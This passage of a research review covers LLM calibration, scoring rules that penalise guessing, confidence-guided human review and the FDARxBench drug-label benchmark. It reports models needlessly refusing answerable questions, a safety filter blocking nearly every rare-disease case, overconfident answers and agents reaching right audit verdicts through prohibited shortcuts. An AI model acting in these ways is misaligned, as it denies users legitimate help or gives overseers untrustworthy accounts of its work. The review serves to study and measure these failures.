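Developers rarely publish the calibration results needed to answer this question for their latest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They also note that training on human preferences can worsen calibration even while accuracy rises, as OpenAI documented for GPT-4, so calibration may not improve by itself.

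Hsiao's results are the closest to compliance checking, because the task was to judge whether a source supports a text. On 2,700 judgments, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had the same balanced accuracy (the average of recall over the two classes), 81.3%, but calibration error was 8.0% for GPT-4o and 12.7% for GPT-5.4. Calibration error also rose slightly with each version of Claude Sonnet, from 8.4% for version 4 to 10.2% for version 4.6, but fell for Gemini Pro, from 17.7% for version 2.5 to 13.1% for version 3.1. All ten models were between 80.6% and 83.3% accurate, so the test can't show what a large gain in accuracy would do. It does show that a newer model can be more overconfident at this kind of check without being more accurate.

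In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four newer models for the probability that each of 675 phase 3 cancer trials had run to completion. AUC here is the AUROC for telling completed trials from stopped ones.

| Model | AUC, 675 older trials | ECE, 675 older trials | AUC, 136 trials settled from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.097 | 0.722 |
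| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.061 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.080 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.251 | 0.574 |

Claude ranked the trials best, but GPT-5.5 had the lower ECE. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials when it saw the full record. When Fezzi ran that prompt six times on 150 of the trials, DeepSeek's forecast switched between 0 and 100 for about a fifth of them, so repeated runs revealed uncertainty that a single forecast didn't show. Fezzi also rescaled the forecasts with a curve fitted to known outcomes. For DeepSeek, this cut the ECE from 0.251 to 0.013, which means the forecasts matched the outcomes more closely on average, but it didn't make them better at distinguishing which trials would stop, as the AUC went from 0.716 to 0.705.

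The scores on the older trials are inflated because information about the outcomes leaked to the models in two ways. First, once a trial ends, its registry record shows how many patients actually enrolled, and stopped trials had typically enrolled about half the number planned. The table avoids this leak by using prompts without the enrolment figure. Second, the models had memorized many of the trials. Given only a trial's design, Claude returned the exact registry number for 69% of the trials and GPT-5.5 for 63%, which would be impossible by guessing.

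Memorization undermines calibration tests as well as accuracy tests. A model that has memorized that a trial finished can give 95% confidence and be right without having assessed the design. Its confidence then looks well founded but is a poor guide to how the model will do on a trial that is still running. Fezzi's main results report calibration only for the older trials, so they don't show how well it held up on the later ones.

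The drop in AUC on later trials may not be due only to memory, because those trials may have been harder to predict. GPT-5.5's training data ends in December 2025 and Claude's in June 2026, by which time 93 of the 136 later trials had been settled. Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 was smallest on those 93 trials, whereas memory of their outcomes would have made it larger. On the 43 trials settled after both cutoffs, Claude's AUC was 0.824, but only nine of those trials had stopped.

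### From examination questions to compliance checks

Calibration and discrimination are mathematically distinct for checklists as well as examinations, so an evaluator has to report both, however accurate the model. Calibration probably also varies between checklist items, as it does between exam topics. Boie and colleagues found that average ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions on skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, and checklist items differ at least as much as medical specialties do. A single ECE for all 37 CONSORT sub-items could hide one on which the model is always confident and often wrong.

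If GPT-5.2 is half as likely to answer "I don't know" as "None of the Above", a compliance checker may use "not reported" more readily than "unclear" or "refer to a reviewer". None of these studies tested those labels on a trial report, but the test is worth doing and would take little more than running the same reports with each set of labels.

The examination scores themselves don't carry over to compliance checking. An examination mostly tests what a model remembers, and each answer is either right or wrong. *Just how sure are you?*, a 2026 study of questions about medical images, notes that right-or-wrong answers simplify calibration and that partly correct answers make it much harder. A compliance checker is given the document, and the reference label may be one of two defensible readings. Low confidence on a disputed item could then be sensible even when the verdict matches the label.

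Checklist errors also differ in severity, and the most serious is passing an item that is missing. A model could have a good overall AUROC because it is confident in its correct "compliant" verdicts and unsure of its false alarms, yet be just as confident when it passes an omission. Evaluators therefore need to measure discrimination within the "compliant" verdicts alone. Hsiao's task doesn't cover omissions either, because it tests only whether a source supports what a text states.

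Leakage could take a different form in compliance checking. If a model's training data included a registry entry describing how a trial concealed allocation, the model may mark that item as reported even when the published article never mentions it. Fezzi's probe would help detect this. The evaluator removes the title and registry number, asks the model to identify the trial, and compares its errors on the trials it can name with its errors on the rest. Training data would not include an unpublished protocol or a new consent form, so a model's confidence could be less reliable on these documents than on the published reports that researchers use to test it.

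## Scoring rules that stop rewarding guesses, and confidence as a guide to human review

Reporting calibration beside accuracy can reveal that a model is overconfident, but a ranking by accuracy still puts that model first if it gets the most answers right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that such rankings help cause the overconfidence. Developers tune and select models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that guesses when uncertain therefore outscores one that answers "I don't know", much as a student gains by filling in every blank on an exam.

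### From free guesses to a stated threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and errors and abstentions both earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average even when p is 1%.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the prompt should state a confidence threshold t, and that an error should cost t/(1 − t) points while an abstention still earns 0. The rule makes answering worthwhile only above the threshold:

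1. The expected score of answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).
2. Multiplying by 1 − t shows that this is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t.
3. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t.

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, which the preprint mistakenly gives as 2. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some Indian entrance examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to state the penalty in the prompt and add it to the benchmarks developers already compete on, instead of creating more specialized hallucination tests.

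The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the ranking can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer it would score −2.10 per question, compared with −0.46 for GPT-5-mini. A model that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0.

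They also tried a simple safeguard on four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score by 0.03 to 0.12 per question.

### The rule applied to one CONSORT item

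Take item 9, on how the investigators concealed the allocation. The model has to say whether the report meets the item or refer it to a person, which counts as abstaining and scores 0. The expected score of giving a verdict is:

| Chance that the verdict is right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
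| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should refer the item, and one that is 80% sure should answer. With only two possible verdicts, a threshold of 0.5 or lower would have no effect, because the more likely verdict always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

A single penalty treats a false alarm and a missed omission as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores differences in the size of errors, but an editor could set a separate penalty for each kind. If a wrong "compliant" loses 9 points and a wrong "non-compliant" loses 1, the model should clear an item only when it is more than 90% sure that the report meets it, flag the item when it is less than 50% sure, and refer it for human review in between.

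The penalty also lowers the score of the program that marks every RCTBench item compliant without reading the reports. At t = 0.75, it would average 0.697 − 3 × 0.303 = −0.21 per item, though it would still score well on an item that nearly every report satisfies.

### The Brier score

A threshold score depends only on whether the model answers. The Brier score instead squares the gap between stated confidence and outcome, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating that confidence honestly. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected score is

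p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, q, and the first is smallest when q = p. For p = 0.7, a stated confidence of 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%, where lower is better. Some other plausible rules reward exaggeration. If the evaluator used the size of the gap instead of its square, the expected score would be 0.42 for 70% and 0.30 for 100%.

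The two approaches are closely related. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, and earns 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. This is the same rule on a different scale. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score equals (accuracy − Brier score)/2. The Brier score therefore suits an evaluator who doesn't know which threshold users will need, while a threshold score is better when that threshold is known.

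However, a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving a wrong answer every time with 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about calibration error. They add that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, so it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers. If a checklist item has only two possible answers, an evaluator can avoid rewarding wrong answers in this way by asking for the probability that the report meets the item, because 0% for "compliant" then means 100% for "non-compliant".

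### Objections to penalties

One objection is that nobody has the authority to set t. The thresholds in use vary widely. The "net score" Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which sets the threshold at 50%. *I-CALM* (2026) tests a prompt that also gives 0.4 for "I don't know", which raises the threshold to 70%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, which sets it at 80%. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI systems that prescribe drugs, 67.4% of clinicians would not permit such a system unless it passed low-confidence cases to a clinician. There was no consensus on who should set the cut-off, and only 5.3% wanted AI companies to do it.

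Kalai and colleagues reply that the threshold can be arbitrary as long as the prompt states it, because one model may then be best at every threshold. They consider it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, which varies with the application and the users. This is less of a problem in compliance checking, where the application is known, so an editor or ethics committee can judge how many unnecessary referrals it would accept to avoid one wrong clearance.

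Penalizing wrong answers can also encourage needless abstention. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four of the stronger models in the 2026 paper scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher. But a checker that refers everything is useless to an editor. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting the share of items answered and by including t = 0, where abstaining gains nothing. They could also deduct points for referrals, since each one takes a reviewer's time. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a referral, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 75% to 70%.

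A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have risen. The models responded to the wording but hardly at all to the stakes. The larger models in the 2026 paper did abstain more as the threshold rose, in all but one case, so this may partly be a weakness of small models. A compliance test should still vary t and check that the referrals change.

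Developers may also train their models to the new score, as they did to the old one, and to some extent the proposal intends this. But a penalty only supplies an incentive, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, and a model can't act on it without a usable estimate of its chance of being right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty teaches a model only one trade-off between answering and abstaining. The paper instead trains models on stated targets and reports competitive calibration. Moon had less success, as a model trained on stated thresholds did not consistently follow thresholds it had not seen in training.

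The alternative is to apply the threshold, t, outside the model. The office collects a confidence figure for every verdict, corrects it against labelled examples, and refers verdicts that fall below t for human review. Referrals then depend directly on t, but the correction may not work on material unlike the examples used to fit it. When Moon fitted a correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at t = 0.75, it did worse than telling the model that it could abstain. A correction fitted on published trial reports could similarly fail on consent forms.

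Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties ignore how a model distributes probability among the options it didn't choose. A wrong "compliant" receives the same penalty whether the model gave "non-compliant" a 45% chance or a 1% chance. The criticism is fair, and it is a good reason to collect probabilities for every label and report a Brier score as well.

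### Adoption by 2026

Adoption of these scoring rules has been slow. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, and nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained errors. The 2026 version of their paper repeats this finding without a newer survey.

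The examples of adoption since then are extra scores and research tests, including Anthropic's net score. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* reports a penalised score beside plain accuracy for systems that answer from retrieved documents. It departs from the proposal by not telling the systems about the penalty, but this lets it measure how often the products abstain in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede this advantage, since real users rarely state a threshold. RCTBench and the other CONSORT tests deduct nothing for a wrong verdict.

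### Can a less accurate checker be safer?

Jeon and Lee inferred that an overconfident model with moderate scores is riskier than a less accurate one whose confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. Whether that is true depends on how the models' judgments are used. Suppose a model makes 1,000 judgments, and a person reviews the 200 with the lowest confidence scores and corrects every error among them.

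Model A makes 150 errors, spread evenly over its confidence levels, so the 200 reviewed judgments contain a fifth of them (30), and 120 remain after review. Model B is less accurate (80% against 85%) and makes 200 errors. If 60% of its errors fall among its 200 least confident answers, the reviewer corrects 120 and 80 remain. If only 30% do, 140 remain. The two models tie at 120 remaining errors if the reviewer catches 40% of B's errors (80 of 200).

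So the less accurate model can be safer, but only if its confidence puts twice as many errors in the review pile as chance would. The comparison also assumes that A's confidence is unrelated to its errors. If A's 200 least confident answers contained 40% of its errors, 90 would remain after review, and B's would need to contain 55% to match that. Good confidence can't make up for any number of errors, because a reviewer who checks 200 judgments can correct at most 200. A model that makes over 320 errors can therefore never beat Model A.

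Model B's advantage doesn't depend on a low ECE. The table gives Model A one confidence level and Model B two alternatives:

| Model and stated confidence | ECE | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 85% on every answer | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| B: 80% on every answer | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| B: 99% on 800 answers and 90% on 200, with 60% of its errors among the 200 | 0.172 | 120 | 80 |

The last version is badly overconfident. It is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, and on only 40% of those it gives with 90% confidence. It still leaves the fewest errors after review, because its confidence is lower where it is more often wrong. Changing the two confidence levels to 90% and 40% would reduce the ECE to zero, but the reviewer would check the same 200 answers and leave the same 80 errors. This version has an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.625 at the break-even point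 of 40% when there are two confidence levels.

Calibration does matter if the office uses a fixed cut-off instead of a fixed number of reviews. A rule to check every answer below 85% confidence would send none of the overconfident model's answers to the reviewer, and all 200 errors would remain. The office can avoid this by using its own labelled documents to choose the cut-off.

Some models' confidence ratings are almost no help in deciding which cases a person should review. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three models, which rated their confidence in diagnoses of 318 cases on a five-point scale. Each model's average rating was 4.1 to 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5, and the average barely changed between cases dermatologists found easy and those they found hard. Referring the low-confidence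 cases would have missed most of the benefit of referral.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review at Google DeepMind. An AI system and online workers separately judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The system judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed with the majority answer. The system was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%.

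On the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the workers were right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts for those 280 and the system's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. These figures imply that the system made about 236 errors and that 111 of them, or 47%, were among the 15% of sentences sent for review. Low confidence was therefore a good guide to the system's errors, but the workers made about 80 errors on the same sentences, so the review reduced the total by only about 30.

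Reviewers of that quality would change the result of the example above. If they were right on 71.3% of any 200 judgments, they would get 57 wrong. Reviewing Model A's output would then increase its errors from 150 to 177. Model B would end with 137 errors if 60% of its original errors were in the review pile, and it would need at least 54% of them there to beat Model A without review. Trained methodologists should do better than online workers, but an office ought to measure its reviewers' accuracy before assuming that they correct every error.

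### What reviewers do with displayed confidence

In those tests the workers saw nothing from the AI system. Jain and colleagues then ran ten experiments that varied what the system showed the workers. When it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, the workers relied on it too much. When it displayed only search results and selected quotations, it helped the workers where the system's verdict was right and did not harm them where it was wrong. With this help the combined accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies the workers were right on about 85% of the 280 sentences. The benefit faded as workers gained practice, and the displays that included the system's opinion eventually did harm.

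Clinicians also defer to high confidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images, first alone and then in four stages with increasing help from a system that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores raised their trust and lowered their diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made them agree with the system less and take longer, as a warning should. The group was small and everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies of showing clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this information improved performance overall but worsened it when the AI was highly certain.

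Showing evidence beside the verdict carries a similar risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also rated whether each citation supported the answer, and how they treated the advice differed greatly with these ratings. The last row of the table comes from *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a separate experiment with dermatologists.

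| | Took correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, no citation seemed to support the AI | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| Chanda and colleagues, at least one seemed to | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| *Psychological Factors* | 139 of 1,384 (10.0%) | 487 of 569 (85.6%) |

The dermatologists in the last row ignored nearly all the advice that would have helped them, so deference is not universal. The most worrying figure, 8 of 23, comes from few decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the questions on which a wrong answer looks well supported may just be harder. But the difference is large and its direction is plausible.

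On this evidence, the safest arrangement for compliance checking is to use the model's confidence to choose what a person reviews, then hide the confidence and the verdict from that person. The reviewer would see the passages the model found and judge them independently. This works less well when the trial report omits a required item. A model that confuses randomisation with allocation concealment will offer a passage about the random sequence, which a hurried reviewer may accept as evidence of concealment. If the model finds nothing, the reviewer has to search the report.

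Some displays of uncertainty may discourage that search. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning checked links and web pages less than people who saw no scores. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. None of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy.

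## FDA drug-label questions that have no answer

When a model finds no relevant passage, the reviewer can't tell whether the document lacks the information or the model missed it. This can be tested directly with drug labels, meaning the full prescribing information that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves for each drug, including its uses, doses and warnings. In March 2026, Xiong and colleagues, from Stanford, the University of Washington and the FDA, released FDARxBench, a set of 17,223 questions about 700 labels, which they later revised. The labels don't answer 3,935 of the questions, and on these the model should abstain, which this literature calls refusing. Most of the ten models they tested refused nearly all of these questions, but also refused many that the labels do answer.

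### What an assessor needs from an answer

Xiong and colleagues built the benchmark for generic drug assessment. Among other things, FDA assessors check that a generic delivers the drug into the blood at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. The label helps because it describes, for example, how food affects absorption and whether patients with kidney disease need a lower dose.

An assessor has to be able to trace an answer to a passage in the label, because even a correct answer has to be looked up if it has no source. If the label doesn't contain the answer, the model should refuse to give one, because an invented dose adjustment can look just like a real one. It should not fall back on what it learned in training, which may be outdated or apply to another formulation of the drug.

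The FDA already uses such systems. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes Elsa, an agency-wide language model that helps staff write and summarise reports, and the agency's plans to use AI agents in reviews of products before approval. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built by FDA staff that finds side effects in labels and cites the relevant text so that people can check its results.

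### How Xiong and colleagues made the questions

Language models wrote most of the questions. The 9,888 factual questions, such as one about the starting dose of the drug Wakix (8.9 mg once a day), each draw on a single section of a label. Another 3,400 require facts from two sections. For the unanswerable questions, Xiong and colleagues started from templates, such as a question about what level of a blood marker should trigger treatment with a drug. They filled in a marker, condition or other entity that a keyword search had not found in the label, and a model reworded the question.

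Simple rules and then a model filtered the questions. Three FDA reviewers rated 50 of them for relevance to drug review and agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.72. The filtering model was much more lenient than the reviewers. Its published precision, recall and accuracy fit only one set of counts, in which it accepted 45 of the 50 questions, including 11 of the 15 that most reviewers considered irrelevant. Xiong and colleagues write that they tuned the filter to exclude doubtful questions even if that meant losing good ones, but on relevance it mostly erred by keeping irrelevant ones.

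### Two models with the same score and opposite errors

Given the whole label, the models averaged 53% accuracy on factual questions and 40% on two-section questions. When Xiong and colleagues supplied only the right passages, accuracy rose to about 80% on factual questions and 65% to 82% on two-section questions, so much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence. Accuracy on factual questions was also lower for longer labels.

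Refusal F1, which treats refusals as the class to detect, did not follow accuracy. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest score, 0.796. The appendix gives the error rates behind these scores, shown here for six of the ten models. The last column applies those rates to the full number of questions of each type:

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Factual questions wrongly refused | Two-section questions wrongly refused | Implied refusal F1 |
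|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 13.3% | 17.9% | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 15.0% | 19.3% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 16.9% | 34.1% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.3% | 19.7% | 30.8% | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 11.1% | 17.4% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 20.7% | 36.6% | 0.70 |
| Average of all ten | 96.6% | 17.4% | 28.2% | 0.73 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 have the same F1 but make different proportions of each type of error. By this calculation, Opus answered about 890 unanswerable questions and refused about 1,690 answerable ones. GPT-5.2 answered only about 50 unanswerable questions but refused about 3,290 answerable ones. An assessor who is most worried about invented doses should prefer GPT-5.2, while one who mainly wants to save time might prefer Opus.

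Xiong and colleagues write that they emphasise precision because invented answers are a critical failure. But their published score of 0.796 fits the appendix only if refusals are the class to detect. If answers were that class, Llama-3.1-8B would score about 0.92. When refusals are the class to detect, invented answers lower recall, while needless refusals lower precision. Precision is about 0.64 for Opus and 0.54 for GPT-5.2, so an office that followed their advice would choose Opus, which invents more answers.

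Refusal F1 also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A model that refused exactly the unanswerable questions and got every other question wrong would have a perfect score. Llama-3.1-8B's first place therefore shows that it refused fewer answerable questions than most models, which is useful only if its answers were correct.

The score also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. They make up 23% of the benchmark, and about 54% of GPT-5.2's refusals are correct. If 5% of an office's questions had no answer and the error rates stayed the same, only about 17% of the model's refusals would be correct, so the assessor should look again for an answer when it refuses.

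### Too cautious and too confident at once

Language models do not always seem to be overconfident. In RCTBench, they passed items that the trial reports had omitted, but on the drug-label questions they more often said information was missing when it was there. GPT-4o-mini, the strict grader that Srinivasan and colleagues used, refused 20% of the factual questions.

Yet the same models also gave many wrong answers. The average model answered 53% of the factual questions correctly and refused 17%, leaving about 30% graded wrong. Some of those answers may have been acceptable. GPT-5.1, one of the tested models, did the grading, and in a small check it accepted only eight of the 12 factual answers that people accepted. More caution on every question would add to the needless refusals, so the models need to get better at telling which questions they can answer correctly. Xiong and colleagues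 did not ask them how confident they were, so the benchmark can't show whether the models were sure of their wrong answers.

Poor searching may explain much of the over-refusal. A model that refused whenever it found no close match would refuse nearly every question with an inserted entity, but also every answerable question whose passage it missed. Its high refusal rate on unanswerable questions would then be weak evidence that it can recognize the limits of its knowledge. Comparing false refusals with and without the right passages supplied would test this explanation.

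Some of the refusals counted as errors may also have been sensible. One machine-written question was why raloxifene tablets must be stored at room temperature despite being contraindicated in pregnancy. An FDA reviewer noted that the question wrongly connects the two facts. Refusing such a question still counts as a false refusal, which may partly explain why the rate is higher for two-section questions.

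*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) also found excessive caution. It altered answerable questions and their source passages in 176 ways, some of which made the questions unanswerable. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. The 60% figure is probably too high for ordinary questions, because the answerable questions in the test contained a subtle flaw that should not stop a good model from answering. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (a correlation of −0.78). Larger models were not reliably better at refusing, even when they were better at answering, which is a good reason to measure refusal separately.

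Newer models vary widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions about Arctic science when the correct answer was among the options. The Gemini models abstained on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 48%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, so abstention here seems to depend mostly on the model and very little on whether a correct answer is available. By contrast, GPT-5.2 refused to answer 99% of the unanswerable questions in FDARxBench and about 25% of the answerable ones.

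A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that safety filters blocked nearly every case in a test of rare-disease diagnosis, and the model returned empty text. Three other models refused none of the cases. Label-checking software should record such blocks separately, because an assessor could otherwise take an empty response to mean that the label does not answer the question.

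### Scoring the cited passages

Xiong and colleagues divided each label into numbered passages and required the models to list those supporting each answer. They compared this list with the passages used to create the question. The best citation F1 was 0.53.

This figure probably understates how often the citations were good, because labels repeat themselves. Suppose a question about a dose came from passage 12, and passage 40 states the same dose:

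| Passages cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 and 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assessor could verify the answer equally well in all three cases. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest accepting any of several equivalent passages. For a factual question, one valid passage should be enough, much as Jiang and colleagues accepted one correct sentence per CONSORT item. A two-section question would need a valid passage for each fact.

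Matching passage numbers also doesn't show that an answer is grounded in the text. A model can correctly cite passage 12 and still misread the dose in it, so the evaluator has to compare the answer with the passage. Xiong and colleagues recommend such a check as future work. They also report recall on its own, reasonably arguing that a missing piece of evidence usually harms an assessor more than an extra one.

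### Are the unanswerable questions too easy?

Refusing 97% of the unanswerable questions is impressive only if those questions are hard to recognise as unanswerable. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argue that a good unanswerable question should be relevant to the passage, and that the passage should contain a plausible wrong answer, such as another date when the question asks for a date. They had people write over 50,000 such questions. The best system at the time scored 15 to 22 F1 points lower on these than on test sets with automatically generated unanswerable questions.

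Many of the FDARxBench questions appear to fail the first requirement. Nine of the 50 that the FDA reviewers rated appear to come from the refusal templates. One asks how often to monitor INR, a measure of blood clotting, in haemodialysis patients who take Allegra Allergy, an antihistamine. Four of the nine concern INR and four mention haemodialysis. The published ratings mark eight of the nine as irrelevant to drug review. The FDA's *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026), a notice for a talk on the benchmark, describes the questions that models should refuse as "impossible or nonsensical".

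A simple program that searches the label for each question's main terms, and refuses if one is missing, might do as well as the models. Since Xiong and colleagues used a keyword search to confirm that the inserted entity was absent, this program should catch nearly every unanswerable question without understanding any of them. Its false refusals would come mostly from questions worded differently from the label. Comparing the models with this baseline would show how much of their performance depends on reading comprehension.

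The FDA notice describes a public model that the team trained on part of the benchmark and tested on the rest. If the questions in both parts use the same templates, a model could improve its refusal score by learning to recognise those templates.

String matching can also produce wrong reference labels. A search for "heart attack" finds nothing in a label that says "myocardial infarction", so the benchmark would penalise a model that answered correctly. Wu and colleagues note that the FDA does not require labels to use standard terms for side effects. In their test of finding drugs by brand name, the model recognised 2,037 drugs but gave 189 of them under another name, such as risedronate sodium for Atelvia. The model filter in FDARxBench should remove some of these errors. The agreement figures from a check of ten refusal questions imply that people found two answerable and that the filter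 had rejected both. Ten questions are too few to estimate how many errors remain.

Real gaps in a label are often partial. A label may give doses for adults and teenagers but not for younger children. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) points out that the text may partly answer the questions people really ask, whereas questions about made-up entities are clearly unanswerable. The best response to a partial gap states what the label gives and what it leaves out. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which combines 16 datasets, counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention. FDARxBench instead requires a fixed code when the label has no answer, and has no code for a partial answer. An auditor of patient records faces the same difficulty when a record only partly settles whether a patient was eligible.

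Missing information may also be the easiest reason for refusal to recognise. Of the six kinds of flaw in RefusalBench, models handled missing information best. They almost always failed on mismatches in detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the text gives only two salaries. A similar mismatch occurs when a drug label reports a side effect for all patients and the assessor asks about patients over 75.

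A harder test could start from the 9,888 factual questions. The evaluator would ask each question twice, once with the full label and once with the passages that contain the answer deleted. The question's wording would then not reveal whether the label answers it, and the related passages that remain could still lead the model to a wrong answer. AbstentionBench made some of its questions in a similar way, by removing context that a problem needs. For drug labels, the evaluator would first have to find every passage that states the answer, because the recorded passage may not be the only one. The same list of passages would make the citation scores fairer.

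## Auditing patient records: right verdicts reached by unsound investigations

A drug label is a single document, so an assessor can check a model's answer against the passage it cites. The evidence about a patient is spread across laboratory results, prescriptions, notes and scan reports, so an auditor also needs to know whether the model looked in the right places. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tested both the verdict and the investigation behind it for 16 AI systems, each a language model combined with software that lets it use tools. The study came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI models, and universities including Stanford and Vanderbilt. The best system gave the right verdict in 76.1% of cases. Depending on the system, between one in sixteen and one in five right verdicts came from an investigation that took a shortcut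 the benchmark's clinicians had prohibited.

The task is retrospective clinical audit, which *Secondary Use of Electronic Health Record* (2020) describes as an analysis of the care provided against benchmark standards. It is closely related to trial monitoring. In both, the checker reconstructs a timeline from scattered records, applies a written rule to it and has to notice when evidence is missing. But a trial monitor applies the trial's protocol and Good Clinical Practice, and also checks matters such as consent, which CliniCARE-Bench does not cover.

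### How the audits work

The benchmark has 25 scenarios, each of which pairs an audit question with rules clinicians wrote for answering it. In one, the auditor checks whether doctors switched to a narrower antibiotic once laboratory results allowed it. Chatrath and colleagues applied each scenario to 30 patients, for a total of 750 cases. The patients come from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a single academic medical centre.

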